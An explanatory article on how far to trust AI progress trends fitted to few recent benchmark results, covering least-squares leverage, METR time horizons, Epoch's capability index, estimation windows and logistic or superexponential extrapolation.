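# How far to trust AI progress trends fitted to one or two recent benchmark results

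## What is a trend fit, and what are AI forecasters fitting?

A trend fit is a line or curve that runs as close as possible to past results. Forecasters extend it to predict later ones. In AI forecasting, the results are mostly scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each new AI model adds one dated score. A line through the scores gives a rate of progress and a rough date by which systems may reach an important level, such as completing a task that takes a programmer a month.

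When a new model scores well above the existing trend line, forecasters must decide whether progress has sped up, with only one or two results to go on. They faced this decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates placed the model on trend on one widely used index, while on Anthropic's own version of that index it looked like about six months of progress in two months. To judge such a result, a forecaster has to know how the line was fitted and what each point on it represents.

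### Fitting a straight line

The simplest trend fit is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the score, t is the time in years since the series began, a is the line's value at the start, and b is its slope in points per year.

The usual way to choose a and b is least squares. A result's residual is how far it lies above or below a line, and least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one residual of 6 adds as much to the sum as four residuals of 3.

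Suppose five record-setting models arrive half a year apart and score 130, 136, 144, 149 and 156. The least-squares line starts at 130 and rises 13 points a year. Its residuals are 0, −0.5, +1, −0.5 and 0, so it fits the past scores very well. Extended by another half-year, it predicts 162.5, but the sixth model scores 169. The residual is +6.5, which equals half a year of progress at the old rate. If the forecaster refits the line with the new point included, that point pulls the line towards itself. Statisticians call the strength of this pull the point's leverage.

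*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, fits its basic trend this way. The fit is unweighted, so a score based on little evidence counts as much as a well-supported one.

Some quantities grow by multiplication, and a straight line suits them badly. Imagine that the longest task a model can handle goes from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8, at half-year intervals. On an ordinary chart the curve gets steeper and steeper. Take the base-2 logarithm of each value and the series becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, which is a straight line with a slope of two doublings a year. The doubling time is one divided by that slope: six months. (With natural logarithms it is 0.693 divided by the slope.)

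On a logarithmic scale, the step from 4 hours to 8 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2, even though it adds more hours, so it does not by itself count as acceleration. Progress accelerates on this scale only when the doubling time shrinks. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential, and the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who expects progress to slow can instead fit a curve that flattens towards a ceiling, called an asymptote.

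### How METR makes a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the series that forecasters extend most often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes.

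METR first collects tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds out how long each one takes people. Picking out the shell script from four files takes a person three seconds, writing a Python script that converts data between formats takes 56 minutes, and writing custom code to speed up a financial backtesting tool takes eight hours. To get these times, METR pays professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The current suite holds 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of them use a time supplied by an expert because usable human timings were missing.

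Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Models pass most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. METR runs a smooth falling curve through the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the passes and fails. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is two hours, p is 80% for a half-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour one.

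The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

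METR then fits a trend by running a least-squares line through the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. Kwa and colleagues found horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Across the whole series, the fitted horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4 times a year. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not build in the steady growth. But each horizon is itself estimated from a fitted curve, and any error in that curve carries into the trend.

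Others then extend the line to make forecasts. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits one line to models since 2023 and another to models since 2019, and uses them to estimate when the horizon would reach a working day, week, month and year. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours because METR considers such values unreliable with its current tasks. This is sensible, but it removes the newest and highest results, which forecasters most want to know about.

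### How Epoch makes the ECI

A single benchmark can rank models for only a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

The statistics come from item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes, grew up in educational testing as a way to compare students who had sat different exams. It places the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question on the same scale. In the example that *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) uses, an agent of ability 4 has an even chance on an item of difficulty 4. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

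score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The predicted score is 50% when the two are equal. Each benchmark also has its own α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

Nobody knows C or D in advance, so the procedure estimates all of them together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

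This works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. In Epoch AI's data for three mathematics benchmarks, the small model Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder competition set. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common among these scores, but GPT-4 shares one with each of them, so the fit can place all three models on one scale.

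The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a slope in ECI points is meaningful only in comparison with other slopes. The same page estimates that, when the index launched, each doubling of METR's time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points. A straight line in the ECI therefore corresponds roughly to a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon.

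An index combines several benchmarks, so a quirk in any one of them affects it less. A single number still hides how a model's performance varies across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of benchmarks can therefore determine whether a model looks ahead of trend. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks, and its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

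An index counts as one benchmark for trend fitting, even if it combines forty tests, because it puts only one point on the chart for each model, at one date. The forty tests give a forecaster a better measure of how capable that model is, but not forty observations of whether progress has sped up.

### Which models get onto the line

Forecasters usually fit the line to a frontier series, which includes only the models that set a new record when they came out. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, for example, o3-pro entered the series in June 2025 with an ECI of 147.5, just ahead of o3 at 147.1. Grok 4 came out a month later but didn't enter the series because it scored only 146.9. GPT-5 entered in August at 150.

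Epoch fits one line to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and another to models without that training. The reasoning line is fitted to 13 record-setters since September 2024 and rises 14 points a year, while the other is fitted to 10 and rises 6 points a year. The table includes more than a hundred other models, which don't affect either line. The record-setters' scores lie close to the lines. For instance, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, when the reasoning line was at 160.1.

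The rule suits anyone who wants to know what the best systems can do, but under it a model far above the line enters the series on its release day, while a disappointing one never enters. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch's table had beaten it by mid-August, when the extended line had reached 164.5. That gap is well within the normal scatter, but the fitted series contained no data point that reflected it. A slowdown appears in such a series only when the next record arrives and lands below the line.

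Epoch AI checked its findings using other ways of choosing the data, and the broad conclusions held. One check used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another filled in daily values along a line between successive records, so that a burst of frequent releases would not by itself look like faster progress. METR's series is also incomplete because METR does not measure every model. As of its May 2026 update, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

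### Four readings of a high last point

In the invented series from earlier, the sixth model scored 169, above the 162.5 expected from a trend of 13 points a year. Four things could have produced that score, and the chart looks the same on release day in every case.

The result may be noise, because the model happened to suit these tests or got lucky on a few tasks. In that case the underlying trend has not changed, and a year later the best model scores about 175.5, on the old trend line. In a frontier series, the first sign is a pause in new records, since the old trend takes half a year to reach 169.

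Or the developers found something that lifted performance once. Progress then continues at 13 points a year from the higher level, and the best score a year later is about 182. After a one-off jump like this, a forecaster should move every predicted date half a year earlier and keep the slope the same.

A lasting change of slope produces very different later scores. If the rate doubled to 26 points a year just after the fifth model, the sixth would score exactly 169, and the best model a year after that would score 195. The breakpoint is the date of the change, and the slope ratio is the new slope divided by the old one, here 2. A jump and a change of slope can also occur together. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a sudden rise in level and a trend roughly two to three times as fast.

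Finally, the measurement may have changed. Perhaps the testers gave the sixth model better tools or replaced some of the tasks. The old models would then also score higher under the new conditions, so retesting them would close the gap, and nobody has to wait a year to do that. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, which made the trend slightly flatter even though the models were the same.

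In METR's first paper, the newest model, o3, lay above the long-run trend line with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that scatter of the usual size would rarely put a model so far from the line. o3 stayed high when Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks in other ways. These results count against noise and against an effect of the scoring method. They can't distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, because the two differ only in where the next models land. Kwa and colleagues suggest only that the trend may have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

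## How much can one new result move a straight-line trend?

The sixth model in the invented series scored 6.5 points above a line that rose 13 points a year. A forecaster who refits the line to all six results gets a slope of 14.9 points a year, while one who fits only the last two gets 26. The slopes differ because the forecasters use different windows, or ranges of dates included in the fit. A single result moves a trend more when the window holds few other results or when those results are close together in time.

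### The pull of the last point

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the scores:

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / S, with S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the average date and S measures how widely the dates spread around it. A result close to the average date has almost no weight in the slope, so it can be far too high while barely changing the slope. A result's weight grows in proportion to its distance from the average date, and the newest result is always at one end.

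Leverage measures the pull on the height of the line. Stanford University's *Diagnostics II* defines it as the weight of an observation's own value in the fitted value at that point. If a model has a leverage of 0.4 and its score goes up by 10 points, the refitted line at its date goes up by 4. For a straight line through n results, Chen, in *Leverage and Influence*, gives the formula

h = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)²/S

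A result's leverage, meaning how strongly its score influences the fitted line, depends only on the dates of the results. A forecaster can therefore calculate the next model's leverage before anyone has tested the model.

Suppose the results come at equal intervals, numbered 1 to n. The average date is (n + 1)/2, the last result lies (n − 1)/2 beyond it, and S comes to n(n² − 1)/12. Putting these into the formula gives the leverage of the last result:

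h = 1/n + 3(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) = (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1))

When a least-squares line is fitted to n evenly spaced results, raising the last result by one unit raises the slope by 6/(n(n + 1)) units per interval. This is the last result's distance from the mean time, (n − 1)/2 intervals, divided by the sum of the squared distances of all n results from that mean.

| Results in the fit | Leverage of the last one | Rise in slope per interval if the last one rises by 1 |
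|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

A line fitted to two results passes exactly through both, so any error in the newer one directly changes the slope. The same error would change the slope much less if the line were fitted to twenty results.

In the invented series, the 6.5-point surprise raises the slope by 6.5 × 6/42, or 0.93 points per half-year. That is 1.9 points a year, which takes the slope from 13 to 14.9. The line also rises by 3.4 points at the sixth model's date, so the model sits only 3.1 points above the new line, about half the original surprise. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University give the general rule that the variance of a residual is (1 − h) times the variance of the scatter, where h is the result's leverage, so high-leverage results tend to have small residuals. A line fitted without the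 new model therefore gives a better measure of how surprising its result is.

A new result moves forecasts for later dates more. With n evenly spaced results, including the new one, the forecast for k intervals after the last result moves by (4n − 2 + 6k)/(n(n + 1)) times the surprise. With six half-yearly results and a surprise of 6.5 points, a forecast one year ahead moves by 5.3 points, and any forecast more than 20 months ahead moves by more than 6.5 points.

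Standard software checks give little warning of this. The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, one for each of the line's two parameters, so the average for n results is 2/n. Course notes from UC Irvine define high leverage as more than twice the average, or 4/n. The newest of several evenly spaced results has a leverage of 4/n − 6/(n(n + 1)), which is always below that threshold. The check therefore never flags an ordinary new release, even though its leverage in a long series is nearly double the average.

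### Why short windows give unreliable slopes

Even if the true trend is a perfectly straight line, the scores scatter around it and the fitted slope comes out a little wrong. The standard error is the typical size of that mistake. If σ is the typical scatter of a result, the standard error of the slope is σ/√S. For evenly spaced results this becomes

σ√(12/(n(n² − 1))) per interval

S grows roughly with the cube of n, so a shorter window is costly. Going from 16 results to 8 raises the standard error from 0.054σ to 0.154σ, nearly three times as much. The invented series shows the slope climbing as the window closes in on the surprising result, while the standard error climbs too:

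| Results in the fit | Slope, points a year | Forecast for one year after the sixth model | Standard error of the slope if σ is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 13.0 | 175.5 | 0.6 |
| All six | 14.9 | 180.8 | 0.5 |
| Last four | 16.4 | 183.2 | 0.9 |
| Last three | 20.0 | 188.0 | 1.4 |
| Last two | 26.0 | 195.0 | 2.8 |

These standard errors understate the uncertainty in slopes fitted to short windows. Forecasters rarely know σ and have to estimate it from the residuals, so the University of Michigan's *STATS 413* uses a t distribution, which has wider tails when there are few results. A 95% interval for the slope extends 2.4 standard errors either side with eight results, 4.3 with four and 12.7 with three. With two results, the line passes through both points and leaves no residuals from which to estimate the error.

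The formula also holds only if all results in the window scatter around a single line and the forecaster chose the window without looking at the scores. If the sixth model's score came from a one-off jump, the true slope is still 13, and the two-point fit has turned the whole jump into a yearly rate. A forecaster who shortens the window because the last result was high will get a steep slope more often than the standard error implies.

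Having more models does not help much if they all come out at about the same time. Three models spread over 18 months determine the slope about as precisely as twelve spread over one year. If a forecaster has only two results, two months apart, they must multiply the difference between the scores by six to get a yearly rate, which also multiplies any error by six. An error of one index point in either score then changes the slope by 6 points a year.

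In Epoch's index, o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August. A line through these two scores rises 15 points a year, close to Epoch's 14 for reasoning models, but the agreement is partly luck. If o3-pro had scored one point higher, the slope would have been 9 points a year, and if it had scored one point lower, 21. If both scores have independent errors of about a point, the standard error of the slope is 8.5 points a year. It would be 1.4 if the two models were a year apart.

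A measurement error shared by all models moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues note that the errors in METR's horizons are highly correlated between models, because a batch of tasks that happens to be hard for its length lowers every model's horizon. They therefore trust the slope more than the horizon of any particular model.

Errors that grow towards the end of the series are worse, because they affect the results that most influence the trend's slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternative ways of fitting the success curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, or 0.62 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Lowering only the last of eight quarterly results by 35% would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 141.

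### Three doubling times from the same data

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which moved METR's series to a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The best model in that release was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each rate from that point gives very different forecasts. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as one month of human work.

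| Models in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) | Horizon after one year | After two years | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 37 hours | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (none given) | 93 hours | 1,612 hours | February 2027 |

The first interval comes from the previous version of the series, which had almost the same doubling time. METR had not retested any model from before 2023 on the new tasks, so it used its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to complete the long trend.

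The fastest forecast is nearly five times the slowest after one year and 23 times the slowest after two. The starting horizon is also uncertain, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, but an error in it would multiply every forecast in the table by the same factor, at most about 2.3, and that factor does not grow with time. The choice of window therefore matters more for forecasts more than a few months ahead.

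The published intervals offer little help in choosing a window because they take the window as given. The interval for models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes both of the other doubling times. This doesn't contradict them, because METR explains that its intervals reflect how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Extrapolating from the interval for the middle row gives 26 to 57 hours after one year and 124 to 604 hours after two, but these ranges assume that models from before 2023 should be excluded.

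There is no interval to quote for the shortest window. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a similar line to models from 2024 and early 2025, they said they had low confidence in it because it rested on seven models. Using it still moved their forecast for a one-month horizon well forward. The long-run trend gave mid-2029, while the recent trend put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

Windows can get shorter still. In February 2026 the blogger akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, estimated a doubling time of 45.5 days from the previous six months of results. Taken literally, that rate would multiply the horizon by about 260 in a year. The same entry gives METR's updated figure for models since 2023, after Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models joined the series: 123 days, with an interval of 100 to 149. The same burst of releases that produced such an extreme rate in the six-month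 window had shortened METR's longer-window figure by only eight days since January. (Both numbers predate the correction that METR made in March.)

### The dispute over long and short windows

People who prefer a short window think the process behind the scores has changed. If developers have found a faster way to improve their models, a line fitted to data going back to 2019 averages the new rate with one that no longer applies, and its predictions will keep coming out too low. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the January release this way. It concedes that the earlier case for a faster trend was speculative because it rested on only six data points, but takes the new figures as confirmation.

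That is too strong, because the January release mostly retested old models, giving a better measurement of roughly the same history. Under the previous version, the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days. The drop to 89 days came from changing the set of tasks, though the two versions overlap heavily in both tasks and models. The post also makes a more moderate forecast than its title suggests, with progress returning to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

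Jonas Moss makes a more modest case against the old data in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). He reanalysed METR's results with a different statistical model, using only the newer version of the series, which starts in 2023. He calls the value of very early points in a forecast questionable and thinks getting the latest results matters more. He estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which matches METR's 131 days. The match suggests that the statistical method makes little difference here, but it isn't independent evidence for the rate, since both estimates use the same test results.

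A commenter from METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves Moss had tried would fit the earlier years badly. Moss then added the early models. His broad conclusions didn't change, but the series now had a visible kink that one smooth trend fits poorly. He still preferred to leave the early models out.

The leverage formula partly supports him. In METR's long trend, the three models from before 2023 are far apart in time, while 11 later record-setters are close together. In a similar layout, with results at years 0, 1.5 and 3 and then one every quarter from year 4 to year 6.5, the oldest result has a leverage of 0.52 and the newest only 0.17. A forecaster who picks the long window to avoid depending on one recent model therefore depends heavily on GPT-2, the oldest model in the trend.

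One of the original time-horizon paper's lead authors addressed this worry in a later note for METR. He argues that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because horizons have since grown by several orders of magnitude and the slope comes out much the same. The imagined layout is fairly consistent with this. Moving GPT-2 from two seconds to half a second shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 177, and moving it to three seconds lengthens it to 203. Those changes are noticeable but small compared with the gap between 196 and 89. He considers the long-run slope the paper's most important result and puts little weight on the exact horizon of any one model. Kwa and colleagues had also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, measured without the very short tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019.

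Economists have studied the same dilemma in series whose behaviour changes at some date. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, ask how much of the data from before the change a forecaster should keep. They show that keeping some of it often gives a lower expected squared error than the standard practice of keeping none. Extending the window further back past the change always increases the forecast's bias, but it also reduces the variance that comes from estimating with few data, at least if the old data were no noisier than the new. Old data are most worth keeping when the change is small, when the scatter increased at the change, and when few results have arrived since.

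Suppose a forecaster has twelve quarterly results with a scatter of 1 point and knows when the slope changed. If the last four results lie on the new slope, a line fitted to all twelve captures only 20% of the change. If only the last two do, it captures 4%. A line fitted to the new results alone has no bias, but its standard error is large because it covers a short window. With four new results, it estimates the new slope better than the twelve-result line if the change exceeds 2.2 points a year. With two, the change has to exceed 5.9 points a year.

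If Epoch's rate of 14 points a year had doubled, the change would easily exceed both marks. So even two results would be quite useful to a forecaster who knew that the rate had changed and when. Forecasters usually know neither, and often use the same two results to decide whether it changed at all. In simulations by Pesaran and Timmermann, even large changes were hard to date when they came late. With 100 observations and a change after the 75th, the average estimate put the change at the 62nd. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window with at least two or three times as many observations as unknown parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six results.

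They also test averaging the forecasts from every possible window, which avoids having to choose one. In the simulations this did well when the change was small. When the change was large and came early enough, estimating its date and dropping the earlier data did better. Averaging METR's three rates on the logarithmic scale gives a horizon of about 40 hours after one year and 307 after two. Recent models enter all three fits and GPT-2 only one, so the average gives new data more weight but still uses the old. But the simulated series had 100 to 200 observations, and METR's has 14 record-setters, so the simulations give only weak support for averaging METR's rates.

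One forecaster at METR made a compromise of this kind by judgement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts that in January 2026 the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Since the recent trend might be faster, the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours and put the 80th percentile at around 40. This forecast was still very close to the long-window trend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the middle rate of one doubling every 131 days gives 45 hours by the end of 2026, and the 89-day rate gives 124. Both are above the forecast's 80th percentile.

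Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, above even what the 89-day rate predicted, and the forecaster judged the January numbers much too conservative. The forecaster also wisely declined to take the 12 hours literally. METR later found that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the long-run trend.

The window chosen for the "before" period matters too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, that slow earlier growth accounts for part of the ratio.

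For METR's series, the window since 2023 is the most defensible default because it leaves out the isolated early models and still has enough results to support an interval. New horizon measurements will not easily show whether it was the right choice, because by November 2026 the three rates imply horizons of 19, 37 and 93 hours, all above the 16 hours beyond which METR's measurements are unreliable.

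## Why do the last points decide where a curved trend ends?

Forecasters who expect growth to slow down or speed up fit curves that, unlike a straight line, have an end point. A logistic curve flattens at a ceiling, and the superexponential curves common in AI forecasting reach infinity on a definite date. Recent results affect these end points even more than they affect the slope of a straight line. In the example below, raising the newest score from 35 to 37 moves the estimated ceiling from 80 to 133, and raising it to 40 removes the ceiling.

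### How three scores determine a ceiling

The formula for the logistic curve is

y = K/(1 + Ae^(−rt))

K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and A sets how far along the curve the series starts. The curve begins almost exactly like exponential growth, climbs fastest when y reaches half of K, and then flattens.

To see how little the early part depends on K, let E be the exponential curve with the same early growth and no ceiling. Then y = E/(1 + E/K), and y falls short of E by a share of exactly y/K. A score at 2% of the ceiling is therefore only 2% lower than it would be if there were no ceiling at all. Here is a series in which E doubles at every interval (the second row skips one):

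| No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.98 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 31.0 | 24.2 |
| 64 | 60.2 | 39.0 |

If each score has an error of 5%, the first two rows are not enough to tell the three columns apart. Telling them apart takes even longer in practice, because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same scores, and a slightly lower rate looks like the effect of a ceiling.

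Three scores are enough to solve for K, A and r exactly. Taking reciprocals of the logistic formula gives

1/y = 1/K + (A/K)e^(−rt)

so the distance between 1/y and 1/K shrinks by the same factor in each interval. For equally spaced scores of 10, 20 and y, this means

(1/20 − 1/K)² = (1/10 − 1/K)(1/y − 1/K)

Most of the terms cancel when the brackets are multiplied out, leaving

K = 4000/(400 − 10y)

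| Third score | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling already reached |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 57 | 58% |
| 35 | 80 | 44% |
| 37 | 133 | 28% |
| 39 | 400 | 10% |
| 40 or more | No finite ceiling | n/a |

The formula for the ceiling simplifies to K = 400/(40 − y), where y is the third score and 40 is the score that a second doubling would produce. The denominator is therefore the gap between the exponential prediction and the actual score. When that gap is small, even a small error in the score changes it by a large proportion. If the third score is 35 with an error of 10% either way, the ceiling could be anywhere from 47 to 267.

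Errors in the older scores also affect the estimated ceiling. If the first score had been 11 instead of 10, a third score of 35 would give a ceiling of 200. But in a longer series, nearby scores help to correct errors in the early ones. The newest score has nearby scores on one side only, and the ceiling affects it most.

### How much of the curve does a forecaster need?

Real series have more than three points, which helps. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis (1994) reported a study run with Alain Debecker that fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the error on each point and the length of the history. The study produced a rule of thumb: if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

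Only the first row of the table above would meet the first condition. But a forecaster can't know whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. In practice, the sign is that gains between results have begun to shrink, which takes another result or two to see.

Even this rule may be slightly generous to logistic fits. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warned that fitting programs generally put the ceiling too low, and that errors in the data make the bias worse. (The same article restates the rule of thumb with 95% confidence instead of 90%.) Modis compensates by making several fits with different weights and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, usually the one that weights recent points most heavily. That may correct the bias, but it also gives the newest results more leverage. A forecast of American Nobel laureates made with this correction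 was still 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that an error of this size was within the expected range. This is a fair defence, but it means users should take the range seriously and not just the central estimate.

Modis also asks for a reason to expect a logistic curve, such as a population that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. Scores on an AI capability index have no obvious limit of this kind, though the supply of chips and electricity they depend on might.

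Without such a reason, a bend in the curve is poor evidence of a ceiling. An epidemic, for example, can slow down without stopping. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, using Spain's official Covid-19 counts. In their model, people who have not caught the virus can enter and leave confinement at home, and infected people recover or die. If confinement is strong enough, the curve bends downwards and infections peak and then fall. If it is a little too weak, the curve also bends downwards as growth slows for a while, but growth then settles into a new exponential phase at a lower rate.

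They fitted the model to data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. They used a Bayesian method, which produced a range of parameter values compatible with the data instead of a single best set. The model matched the past well, but the epidemic peaked in only 26% of the fitted outcomes and merely slowed in the other 74%. The real peak came around 18 April. The forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Even with data to 9 May, three weeks past the peak, estimates of when cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

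In the preprint of *Predictability* (2020), Castro and colleagues fitted their model to only the growth phase of a simulated epidemic. The counts had no errors, yet a wide range of futures still fitted, so bad data were not the main problem. The control measures never brought the simulated virus under control, but 3% of the fitted outcomes had it controlled. From the settings they list, the doubling time in their formula lengthens from under two days to about 31 days, so the curve bends sharply without peaking. Adding more data did not always narrow the range of outcomes. Different combinations of parameters produce nearly the same early curve and diverge only later.

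Castro and colleagues point out that logistic-type curves cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. A forecaster who fits one assumes a ceiling before looking at the data. Suppose METR's time horizon went from doubling every four months to doubling every twelve. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon would predict a ceiling, even though the horizon was still growing exponentially.

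Estimates of a curve's ceiling settle once the turning point has passed, which is late for a forecaster who wants to know the ceiling in advance. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, refitted a flexible S-curve as new days of data came in. The turning point was on 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave a maximum of 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, with an interval of 247 to 250. The settled value was just above the top of the first interval. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, similarly found that the projected final size converged only when the data ran slightly past the turning point.

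### When does a superexponential curve reach infinity?

In the simplest superexponential curve, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, with d below 1. If the latest doubling took T months, the next takes Td, the one after that Td², and so on. There are infinitely many doublings to come, but their total length is finite:

Td + Td² + Td³ + … = Td/(1 − d)

If the last two doublings took 5 and 4.5 months, the ratio between them, d, is 0.9 and the curve reaches infinity in about 40 months. If they took 5 and 4 months, d is 0.8 and the curve reaches infinity in 16 months. Shortening the latest doubling by half a month therefore brings the date forward by about two years. If the latest doubling also took 5 months, growth is exponential and the curve never reaches infinity.

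If P is the earlier doubling time, then d is T/P and the time left is T²/(P − T). As with the ceiling, the forecaster is dividing by a small gap between the newest result and the exponential prediction, which here is P − T.

Measurement error can easily create such a gap. Suppose the horizon really doubles steadily every 5 months, and a new model arrives 4.3 months after the last one. Its true horizon is then 1.82 times as long as the last model's. If testers measure it 10% too high, it looks like a full doubling in 4.3 months, and the formula predicts an infinite horizon in 27 months. METR's real errors are much larger. It has described its error bars as historically a factor of about two in each direction, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise.

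On a curve of this shape, the current level of capability also matters surprisingly little. Suppose each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9) and the latest took 4.5 months (T = 4.5). The trend then goes from a horizon of 16 hours to 125 years of human work in about 31 months, and from a horizon of one hour in about 34. Starting sixteen times lower adds about three months, compared with 18 months under exponential growth at 4.5 months per doubling. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on T and d, which are harder to measure than the current level.

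### The doubling parameter in the AI Futures model

One widely discussed forecast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), relies on a parameter like d. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence. The model estimates when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI that could replace all the coders at a leading AI project. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it for changes in computing power, workforce size and AI's help with research. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. This factor differs slightly from d because it compares doublings by the effective compute they need (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

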